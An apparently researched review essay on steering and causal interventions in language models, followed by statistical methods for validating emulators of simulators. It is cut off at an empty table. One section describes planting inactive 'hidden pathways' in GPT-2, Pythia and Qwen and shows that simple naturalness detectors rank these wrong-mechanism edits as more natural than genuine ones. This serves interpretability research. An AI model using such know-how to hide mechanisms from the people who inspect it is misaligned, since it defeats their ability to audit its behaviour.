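*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026; written in July and rewritten in November) is the closest test inside a language model. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, to predict whether an answer would be correct. A probe is a very simple surrogate for success, and its gradient shows which change in the activations would raise the predicted chance of a correct answer.

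The probes were useful for judging what the model had already produced. When a probe chose which 70% of the model's answers to accept on a set of logic questions, 92.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when the choice used only features such as length and confidence. Kirin also tried steering the model with seven kinds of direction, including the weights of a probe, the gradient of a probe's score, and the difference between average activations on successful and unsuccessful answers. But none of them consistently raised success on held-out questions, and the gradient did no better than a random direction.

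We would expect this if the gradient consisted mostly of the surrogate's errors, but the evidence is thin. The gradient comparison used 18 scored rows, and several of the other tests used six tasks. The best-documented comparison tested a steering adapter trained by trial and error. Its reward rose during training, but on 12 held-out tasks with four samples each, it succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a random direction and 43.8% without steering. A worthwhile benefit could go undetected in samples this small.

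The interventions were also tiny. Kirin added them only at the last token of the prompt, with a strength of at most 0.02, which for a direction of length 1 changes a typical coordinate by about 0.0003. Vitenko's steering vector was as long as the activation itself. Kirin's directions also came from older probes, not the ones used for the paper's main predictions. Kirin guesses that nothing in training tied these directions to the outcomes the probes predict. A probe can detect a sign of success that does not help cause it, and in that case even a perfectly accurate probe would give a useless gradient.

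## How can one tell that an intervention has pushed the network into states it never normally reaches?

An off-distribution activation can cause two separate failures. First, the surrogate's prediction may be wrong because it has no data about such states, and searching for an intervention makes this more likely by moving away from the training data. Measuring the effect in the real network exposes this error. Second, the real network may itself behave abnormally. An intervention can then produce exactly the predicted effect through parts of the network that do nothing on ordinary inputs, and measuring the effect won't reveal this.

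### Activations missing from the surrogate's training data

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give a clear example of the surrogate failing. They made a steering vector for accepting correction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and ran it through an SAE to see which features it contained. The two strongest features had activations of 95.04 and 36.34. When they ran a vector of zeros through the same SAE, the same two features were again the strongest, at 89.06 and 35.94. Nearly all of the steering vector's apparent content therefore came from the encoder's constant bias.

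Ordinary activations share a large component whatever the text, and the SAE encoder's bias offsets it. A vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks this component, so the bias has nothing to offset. Scaling the vector up to a normal length doesn't restore the component. About half of the features active on the prompts were more active when the behaviour was absent, so the vector should also contain negative amounts of them, but SAE coefficients can't be negative. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the coefficients, so that the SAE only receives ordinary activations.

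High reconstruction error can be a warning sign of this kind of failure. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which works with image models, skips steering for any image whose activation the SAE reconstructs poorly. The check needs no labels, but it measures only how well the SAE fits the input, so it can't show how the real network will respond to the steered state.

### How often do interventions create unnatural states?

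In a strict sense, steering almost always pushes a network into states it never normally reaches. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering. Prompts are finite sequences of tokens, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has probability zero of landing exactly on another one. Mishra et al. also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small chat models. This worked for ordinary activations, but for steered ones they found no match even for the first token, and the nearest tokens mostly reproduced the original prompt.

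We can learn little about harm from the theorem, because even a shift of one billionth would miss every natural point. Mishra and colleagues do not settle how close steered states come to natural ones. A more useful comparison would account for the natural spread of activations.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, used the earth mover's distance to compare natural activations with activations changed by three methods. This distance is roughly how far the points in one set must move on average to match the other. The first method adds a difference of average activations, and the second replaces activations with their SAE reconstructions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions such that copying an activation's component along them from one run to another changes the output as intended.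 For all three methods, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

Even copying natural values can create an unnatural state. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, with (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

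### Harmless and pernicious differences

An unnatural state is harmless if nothing later in the network responds to what is unusual about it. If the next step multiplies h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and adding v makes no difference. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the whole remaining network: a change is in the behavioural null space if it leaves the output the same for every activation in a chosen set. For example, if later layers use only the sign of some quantity, changing its size is harmless.

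They call a difference pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention. In their example, a layer has three neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the neurons' activations is positive and B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Neuron n₃ is zero in all four. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where n₃ is 0.5 and the other neurons are zero. This changes the answer to A, as intended, but only through n₃, which natural A states never use. Adding the same vector to the other B state produces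 A through n₁, which one of the natural A states also uses. So a single steering vector can work through different mechanisms on different inputs.

Grant and colleagues then project the steered state onto the line between the two natural A states. The network's answer returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural part caused the effect. But the projected state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A. A state halfway between two natural states need not behave like either of them. The second steered state projects to the same point, so the test would also reject the intervention that succeeded through n₁.

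Hidden pathways matter even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because they can cause what Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes. They extend the example with a third answer, C, which scores n₃ + v − 1, where v depends on the context. B always scores 0.25. In the steered state with n₃ = 0.5, A also scores 0.25, which is enough for the network to choose it, and C scores v − 0.5. At v = 0, the steering works, so someone who tested only in that context would record a success. At v = 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network chooses it, although no natural state would produce C in that context.

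### Training interventions to stay close

To reduce such differences, Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, when they train DAS. For each intervention, they find natural activations that already have the properties the intervention should create, and average them to get a target h*. If ĥ is the activation after the intervention, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

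where cos is the cosine similarity. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the intervention less accurate.

A second test used a small classifier with ten classes and known causal directions. They replaced the usual objective with the penalty, applied only along the directions that DAS had found. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% either way. The penalty also helped when they learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, greater distance during training correlated with lower accuracy on the new group (R² = 0.73).

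The penalty requires natural examples with the wanted properties, which a designer may not have for a new behaviour. Its target is also an average, and the example with A and B shows that an average can behave unlike the states it combines. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

Even a small intervention can activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Suppose two prompts produce the states (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the next layer reads only the second coordinate, which is always 0 on natural inputs. A search for an effective direction might pick d = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the states is (2, 0), and its component along d is (1, 1). Adding this component to the first state gives (0, 1), which makes the second coordinate nonzero and changes the output. The edit has length 1.41, less than the distance of 2 between the natural states.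 Copying the whole second state would not change the output, because its second coordinate is also 0.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found such a direction in an MLP of a language model. The test prompts mention two people, and the model has to name the right one. Patching along the direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP gave −8% on the same measure. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a direction the earlier work accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. So a larger effect is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the mechanism is wrong.

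### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary language model succeed through the wrong mechanism, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways themselves in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Each planted unit computes

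a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than u·x on any of the test prompts. The units are therefore inactive on every prompt, and the model's decisions stay the same. An intervention can still activate them. To find out whether it did, Liu and Chen switched the units off and checked whether the successful answer disappeared.

Liu and Chen scored each detection method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A useless method scores 0.5. The two simplest methods measure the distance from the changed activation to either the nearest natural activation or a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. On the pronoun task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes, which used planted pathways, tended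 to look more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need larger changes. Two more elaborate measures gave inconsistent results.

Their own method tests the rest of the network:

1. For every MLP neuron after the intervention, record its usual range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer.
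2. Apply the intervention again, but force each neuron to stay in that range, one layer after another.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, relative to a typical natural logit difference.

The score is high if the answer depends on neurons being outside their usual range. The table compares this range test with the distance to the nearest natural activation. "Visible" pathways push individual neurons outside their range. "In-range" pathways spread their signal over 128 neurons and keep each one within its range, so only their combination is unusual. The last column adds a step that first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones.

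| Model and task | Distance, visible | Range test, visible | Range test, in-range | With added step, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronoun | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronoun | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronoun | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronoun | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, verb | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
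| Pythia-1.4B, verb | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verb | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The scores for visible pathways, from 0.82 to 1.00, are high partly because of how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. Some of these pathways consist of new units that are always zero on natural prompts, so forcing them into their usual range switches them off, which nearly matches that definition. The results for in-range pathways are more informative, and no method detected those pathways reliably in every case.

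The experiment also shows how readily a search finds hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with visible pathways in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. Directions learned before the pathways were planted were also affected. When these directions were applied at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength, 31% to 77% of their successes on the same task relied mainly on the pathways.

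In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training cut the share of DAS successes on the pronoun task that came from the pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked much less well when the search could not use the directions that normally carry the information. The search then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from the visible pathways.

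### What happens in unmodified networks?

Liu and Chen also ran the range test on models with nothing planted in them. They counted a success as suspicious if forcing neurons into their usual range removed more than one typical logit difference. For standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none were suspicious in the main runs on Qwen2.5-7B.

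They then barred DAS from the direction it had first learned and from the direction in which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search still changed the answer in 24% to 33% of cases, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The natural signal probably extends over more directions than the two they excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task (about 32%) were suspicious, as were 47 of 155 when they barred the four directions of greatest variation instead of just the first. All of these suspicious successes came from interventions at the last token, where ordinary DAS had only two in 808.

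These figures are shares of successes, and the restricted search changed Qwen's answer only about 6% of the time. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because later layers may react to the forced values and make the answer seem more dependent on unusual activity than it is. The low rates elsewhere also don't rule out wrong-mechanism successes. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of these successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% through in-range ones. The test covers only MLP neurons at the final position and needs a choice between two answers, so it doesn't directly apply to a vector that makes a model write about London.

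### Moving steered states back

A designer can also try to correct an unnatural state before the network uses it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this for simple tasks such as naming the day four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days form a ring, a straight line from one day to another passes through the middle, where there are no natural activations. Steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations gave outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones than steering along a straight line did.

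For language in general, nobody can specify the shape in advance. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, learn it with a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images from noise. They call it the Generative Latent Prior and train it on a billion activations from one layer of a Llama model. During training, they mix each activation z₀ with random noise ε,

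z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

and the model learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following this direction backwards in small steps turns noise into a realistic activation. To correct a steered activation, they add the steering vector, mix the result with an equal share of noise (t = 0.5), and remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs unusual details, and the model fills them in with more typical ones. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the steering.

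Luo and colleagues tested this with SAE features and with vectors for three personality traits and positive sentiment. In each case, the corrected text expressed the target concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter model towards positive sentiment as it continued a sentence about government plans, it wrote "to build a new 1,000,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros. With correction, it described a new railway line, even though the steering vector was a third longer. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

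The improvement doesn't make strong steering safe. In the examples for one personality trait, the corrected and uncorrected texts both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The prior is also a learned surrogate for which activations are natural, and it has errors. Luo and colleagues measured them with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of activations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance from real activations was 5.93 for generated activations and 6.91 for SAE reconstructions. Two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart.

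The prior treats each token separately and uses no information about the purpose of the steering, so it can't distinguish an artefact from a rare state that the designer wants. It also changes the intervention, so a prediction for the original vector may not hold for the corrected one. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether the corrected states work through natural mechanisms, and the poor results of the distance measures suggest that looking natural at one layer isn't enough. They propose using the diffusion model's error to flag unusual activations but haven't tested this.

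### Comparing steering with natural activations

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compare steering with the network's own activations on the same task. In their first example, the edit works as intended. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where this bit appears, they edited the activation to represent the opposite value and left the text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had supplied a value for the model to use rather than a fixed answer.

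The next test used function vectors, which are averages of what selected attention heads output on prompts that demonstrate a task. On the task with moves, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that hold the bit. The two methods had fairly similar success rates, although they changed the activation in very different ways.

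For the main comparison, they used present-to-past conversion in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model. They paired prompts whose examples had the right answers with prompts whose answers were shuffled, and tried to restore the task in the shuffled prompts. The table gives the gain in the correct answer's score relative to copying the last token's natural activations at the chosen layer and all later ones.

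| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, shortened to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The full-size vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the paired natural activations. So steering succeeded without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer, which one can't tell from the success rate alone. Shih and colleagues also added other vectors of the same length. In Llama, these had little or no benefit, but in Qwen, three of them worked at least as well as the vector made for the task (0.61 to 0.67), while a random one reached 0.175. Success in Qwen was therefore poor evidence that the chosen direction represents the past tense.

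Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. Copying one token's activation at one layer may also fail because the model keeps the relevant information at earlier tokens or computes it in later layers. The comparison shows that the steered state is unnatural at that point, but not that the answer came through a hidden pathway. Testing for a hidden pathway would require examining the later layers, as Liu and Chen do with their range test.

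## How do statisticians test an emulator of a computer simulation?

Statisticians have been fitting fast approximations to slow scientific programs since the 1980s, and they have developed detailed tests for deciding when to trust one. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014), in *Galaxy Formation*, describe a typical case. Astronomers have counted the galaxies of each brightness, and a simulator called Galform computes the same counts from a theory of how galaxies form. Galform has 17 inputs, such as the rate at which cold gas turns into stars, and each run takes about 20 hours. Trying every combination of a low and a high value for each input would take 131,072 runs, or about 300 years if they ran one after another. Vernon and colleagues therefore use an emulator, a statistical approximation that predicts Galform's output for untried inputs and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

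Checking an emulator against its simulator is easier than checking the simulator against the universe, because anyone with enough computing time can run the simulator again and compare its output with the emulator's. Statisticians handle any mismatch between the simulator and the universe separately, with a discrepancy term.

### Predictions with a stated uncertainty

The most common kind of emulator is a Gaussian process. It treats the simulator's output as a simple trend plus a smooth random deviation with variance σ². The deviations at two inputs x and x′ have the correlation

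c(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/ψ²)

where ψ is the correlation length. Inputs much closer together than ψ should have nearly the same deviation, and inputs several lengths apart should have unrelated ones. A simulator with several inputs gets a separate length for each.

After some runs of the simulator, the emulator's prediction and variance at a new input x are

prediction = trend(x) + tᵀA⁻¹r

variance = σ²(1 − tᵀA⁻¹t)

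Here r lists how far each run's output was from the trend, t holds the correlations between x and the inputs of those runs, and A holds the correlations among the runs. Uncertainty about the trend adds to the variance.

Suppose the simulator has been run once, at x = 0, and its output was 2 above the trend. Let σ and ψ both be 1. At x = 0 the emulator predicts a deviation of exactly 2 with no uncertainty, because the simulator would give the same output again. At x = 0.5 it predicts 1.56 with a standard deviation of 0.63, and at x = 1 it predicts 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.93. By x = 2 the prediction has almost returned to the trend, and the standard deviation is very nearly 1 and stays there at greater distances. Far from every run, the emulator gives only the trend and σ, which both come from runs made elsewhere.

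The formula also uses the same σ and ψ everywhere. If a simulator's output is nearly flat in one region and changes rapidly in another, the stated uncertainty will be too large in the flat region and too small in the other.

### Comparing the emulator with new runs

The original runs can't test the emulator, since it reproduces them exactly. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, instead run the simulator at new inputs, called validation points, and compute a standardised error for each:

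standardised error = (simulator output − prediction) / predicted standard deviation

If the emulator is valid, about one error in 20 should be larger than two of its predicted standard deviations, in either direction. Many more would mean that those standard deviations are too small.

Checking the errors one at a time can miss a serious fault. Suppose two validation points are close together. The emulator gives both predictions a standard deviation of 0.2 and gives their errors a correlation of 0.9. The simulator's output then turns out to be 0.2 above the prediction at one point and 0.2 below it at the other. The standardised errors are 1 and −1, which look ordinary. But a correlation of 0.9 means that when the emulator is too low at one point, it should be too low by a similar amount at the other. The difference between the errors should have a variance of

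0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

and so a standard deviation of about 0.09. The actual difference is 0.4, about 4.5 times as large.

The squared Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. If e lists the errors and V is the covariance matrix that the emulator predicts for them, it is

D² = eᵀV⁻¹e

For two points with standardised errors z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, this becomes

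D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20

For a valid emulator, the average value of D² equals the number of validation points, which is 2 here. With normal errors, a value above 20 would occur about once in 22,000 tests. If both errors had been +0.2, D² would have been only 1.05. A value far below the average is also a warning, because it suggests the emulator's uncertainty estimates are too large.

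### Locating the fault

D² is a single number, so it doesn't show where the emulator goes wrong. Bastos and O'Hagan therefore break it into errors that should be uncorrelated, each tied to one validation point. In the example, the first error is 0.2/0.2 = 1. Given that error, the emulator expects the second to be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.087. The actual error is −0.2, so the decorrelated error is

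(−0.2 − 0.18) / 0.087 ≈ −4.36

The squares of 1 and −4.36 add up to 20, so nearly all of D² comes from the second point. The simulator's output changes more between the two points than the emulator allows, which suggests that the correlation length is too long.

The result depends on the order of the points. Bastos and O'Hagan start with the point whose prediction is most uncertain, then repeatedly add the point whose prediction is most uncertain given those already chosen. They call the results pivoted Cholesky errors, after the matrix method that finds this order. The earlier points nearly determine the predictions at the last ones, so the last errors mainly test the assumed correlations.

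| Pattern in the errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One large standardised error | A local problem, which a few more runs nearby can confirm |
| Large standardised errors with the same sign in one region | A wrong trend, or a simulator that behaves differently there |
| Large standardised errors close to the original runs | Correlation lengths that are too long |
| Large standardised errors with no clear pattern | A value of σ that is too small |
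| Large decorrelated errors early in the sequence | A poor estimate of σ, or variability that differs between regions |
| Large decorrelated errors late in the sequence | Correlation lengths that are too long, or the wrong correlation function |

Unusually small errors generally suggest the opposite mistake. Bastos and O'Hagan advise caution with these interpretations because the parts of an emulator interact. Decorrelated errors can also hide a wrong trend. If the emulator is too low at several neighbouring points, only the first error may stand out, because the calculation uses it to predict that the emulator will be too low at the other points as well.

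In their first test case, a function with two inputs, they fitted an emulator to 20 runs and tested it on 25 more. The squared standardised errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell within their 95% intervals. But D² was 70.4, whereas for a valid emulator it would have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.4. The two largest decorrelated errors came late in the sequence, at points where the first input was below 0.2. The function changes steeply in that region, and the original runs had covered it poorly.

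Bastos and O'Hagan then added the validation runs and five further runs to the training data. The first input's correlation length fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and σ² rose from 3.3 to 4.9. They needed another 30 runs to test the new emulator, because its training data now included the old validation runs. D² was 51.1, still too high but much closer to the average of 30.

Their second case was a simulator with five inputs that models how a plant canopy reflects light. They fitted the emulator to 150 runs and tested it on another 100. D² was 750, when a valid emulator would be expected to give about 100. Plotting the errors against each input showed that the simulator behaved differently once one input passed about 700. Bastos and O'Hagan couldn't run the simulator again, so they moved half of the test runs into the training data, allowed the trend to curve with that input, and modelled the logarithm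 of the output. On the other 50 runs, D² was 63.9, which is not unusual for a valid emulator. The test wasn't fully independent, though, because those 50 runs had helped to reveal the problem.

An emulator can also fail these tests and still be useful. With very many training runs, the stated uncertainty becomes tiny, so errors too small to matter in practice can be many standard deviations large. Bastos and O'Hagan say that whether an emulator is good enough depends on its use.

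### Choosing the validation points

Bastos and O'Hagan say that validation points should cover the whole region in which people will use the emulator. The fault in their first case would have been much harder to find if the first input had been above 0.2 at all 25 points. A good result on validation points is weak evidence of how well the emulator performs outside the region those points cover.

Random test points are the simplest choice, but *Model predictivity assessment* (Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues, 2022) points out that a small random sample may leave large gaps or fall too close to the training runs. The paper compares methods that place new points in the gaps. Errors are usually largest far from the training runs, so a plain average over such points overstates the emulator's average error. Fekhari and colleagues correct this by modelling how the error varies between points and using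 that model to weight each measured error. They cite earlier results in which the weights mattered much more than the exact choice of points, provided that the points filled the gaps. The unweighted errors in the gaps are more informative for someone more concerned about the worst errors than the average.

Some validation points should be close to training runs, since large errors there reveal correlation lengths that are too long. The mogp-emulator software manual's *Discussion* of validation samples adds that a test should check whether the simulator's output is closer to the prediction where the emulator's predicted uncertainty is smaller. That requires points with both small and large predicted uncertainties.

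### Ruling out settings in waves

Fitting an accurate emulator over the whole input space is often wasteful, because most settings give results nothing like reality. History matching discards those settings in stages. For each setting x, it compares the emulator's prediction with the real observation z:

I(x)² = (z − prediction)² / (emulator variance + discrepancy variance + measurement variance)

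The quantity I(x) is the implausibility. A common cutoff is 3, because any distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Run the simulator at settings spread over the remaining space.
2. Fit new emulators to that space only, and test them on runs kept out of the fit.
3. Discard every setting whose implausibility is above the cutoff.
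4. Stop when the emulator's uncertainty is small compared with the other two, when further waves remove little, or when no settings remain.

Suppose the observation is 10, the emulator predicts 14 with a standard deviation of 2, and the other two variances add up to 1. The implausibility is 4/√5 = 1.8, so statisticians keep the setting. If the next wave's emulator predicts 14 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the implausibility rises to 4/√1.25 = 3.6, and they rule it out. A low implausibility may therefore mean only that the emulator is still uncertain. *History matching for functional data* (2025), which applies the method to tsunami warnings in the Indian Ocean, calls the remaining settings "not ruled out yet".

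None of the 993 Galform runs in the first wave matched the observed galaxies acceptably, but Vernon and colleagues used emulators fitted to those runs to rule out 85.1% of the input space. Further waves reduced the remaining space to 5.9%, 1.6% and 0.26%. They then made 2,000 final runs and applied a stricter cutoff, which left 0.039%. They found 306 runs that matched better than any the cosmologists had found before. The emulators improved with each wave, partly because the runs were packed more densely and the output varies more smoothly over a smaller space. Each wave also included 200 runs to test the emulators. In the first three waves, Vernon and colleagues ignored the largest implausibility among the single outputs, because one inaccurate emulator could have produced it.

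Discarding a good setting is the most serious mistake in history matching, because later waves don't return to it. In *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) tested for this mistake in emulators of simulators that model how the quarks and gluons from a particle collision turn into observable particles. They checked that no emulator ruled out a setting they would have kept based on the simulator's own output. In every wave, a few emulators needed repairs, usually a slightly larger σ or one or two extra training runs.

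For one of the two models, which has 19 inputs, the first wave left about 0.3% of the original volume, and two more waves reduced this to about 0.05%. For some pairs of inputs, the remaining volume contained two separate clusters of good settings, and a search for a single best fit could have missed one of them. The spread of some outputs grew after the first wave because the new runs revealed simulator behaviour that the initial thousand or so runs had missed.

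This use of uncertainty gives some protection against the optimiser's curse, because a setting with large estimated uncertainty isn't ruled out, and the next wave runs the simulator there. Iskauskas and colleagues note that this happens at the edges of the input space, where training runs are scarce. The protection fails where an emulator is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is small, so each wave needs new validation runs.

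### An emulator of planet-forming disks

*The Fast & Fourier* (Welzel and McClure, 2026) describes an emulator for simulations of the disks of gas, dust and ice in which planets form. For a disk seen edge-on, the simulator follows packets of light through the dust and computes the spectrum a telescope would record. One run takes 10 to 1,000 processor hours, and fitting one observed disk takes at least 100,000 evaluations. The emulator is a neural network rather than a Gaussian process. Welzel and McClure built it from 41,658 runs, which took about 120 processor years, and kept a random tenth of the runs for testing.

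The median error on the test runs was 4.84%, but the error was above 18.79% for the worst 5% of spectra and above 41.20% for the worst 0.3%. These cases were either at the corners of the input space or, more importantly, very opaque disks. Errors averaged about 13% in the bands where ice and silicates absorb or emit light, compared with about 7% over the whole spectrum. Astronomers need the ice bands to measure how much ice a disk contains.

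Part of the error for opaque disks comes from the simulator, because so little light escapes from them that a run with a practical number of light packets gives a noisy spectrum. Welzel and McClure repeated one of the poorly predicted runs with ten times as many packets and used the result as a reference. In the infrared, the original run differed from this reference by 23%, while the emulator differed by 17% because it had smoothed out some of the noise. This was only one disk, and for the most massive disks even the longer runs may be wrong.

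When they fit observations, Welzel and McClure assume the same percentage emulator error at every wavelength, based on the test runs. They acknowledge that this overstates the error for most of the spectrum and understates it in the ice and silicate bands. They also treat the errors at different wavelengths as independent, although the emulator is on average 1–3% too low in visible and near-infrared light and 1–3% too high at much longer wavelengths. The Mahalanobis distance is designed to detect correlations that differ from those assumed. Even so, when they fitted 512 simulated observations in each of two tests, the emulator recovered the known disk properties without detectable bias, and the stated uncertainties were about right.

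Welzel and McClure tested and used the emulator only within the range of its training runs. They also recommend rerunning the simulator at the settings that a fit selects. When they did this for a real disk, ESO-Hα 569, the new spectra agreed with the emulator's to within its usual test error. The largest differences were again in the silicate and ice bands.

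## What does a discrepancy term add, and why does it fail in extrapolation?

An emulator that passes every diagnostic test still predicts only the simulator. If Galform leaves out a process that shapes real galaxies, a perfect emulator of Galform will be wrong about the sky in the same way. History matching allows for this with a discrepancy variance. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, go further and estimate the mismatch as a function, so that they can correct for it. They describe an observation y under conditions x as

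y(x) = ρ·f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here f is the simulator, θ stands for the best values of its unknown parameters, ρ is a scale factor and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy term δ(x) is the systematic error that remains even with the best parameters. According to Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration*, most later work sets ρ to 1.

For interventions, the real network takes the place of reality and the surrogate that of the simulator. With ρ = 1, δ is the real effect minus the predicted effect, which is the negative of the transfer gap. The noise might come from grading a limited number of generated texts.

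### Estimating the parts together

Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as a Gaussian process, the same kind of smooth random function that statisticians use for emulators. For any trial value of θ, they subtract the simulator's output from the observations. The remainder r should then look like δ plus noise. If δ has mean zero, the log-likelihood of θ is, up to a constant,

−½ rᵀV⁻¹r − ½ log|V|

where V is the covariance matrix of δ at the observed conditions, with the noise variance added on the diagonal. One can maximise this over θ and the constants in V, or combine it with prior probabilities and average over all plausible values.

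Suppose there are two observations, the noise variance is 0.01, and δ has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two conditions. If the simulator is too low by 1 at both, then rᵀV⁻¹r is 2/1.91, or about 1. If it is too low by 1 at one and too high by 1 at the other, the value is 2/0.11, or about 18. Without δ it would be 200 in both cases. The discrepancy term therefore penalizes smooth errors much less than erratic ones. This also causes the trouble, because any θ that leaves a smooth error is now nearly as acceptable as the right one.

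When the simulator is slow, an emulator must replace f, and Kennedy and O'Hagan fit the emulator, θ and δ together. *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, from Gramacy's textbook, recommends fitting the emulator to simulator runs alone before estimating θ and δ, because the real-world data can otherwise distort the emulator until it no longer matches the simulator.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, study the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. In theory the output is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. Friction reduces the real output to

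0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope at x = 0, where friction has no effect yet. With β = 0.65, the discrepancy is

δ(x) = −0.0325x² / (1 + 0.05x)

which is −0.03 at x = 1 and −0.43 at x = 4.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) ignores δ and fits a line through the origin. Each cell gives the estimate of β, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
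|---|---|---|---|
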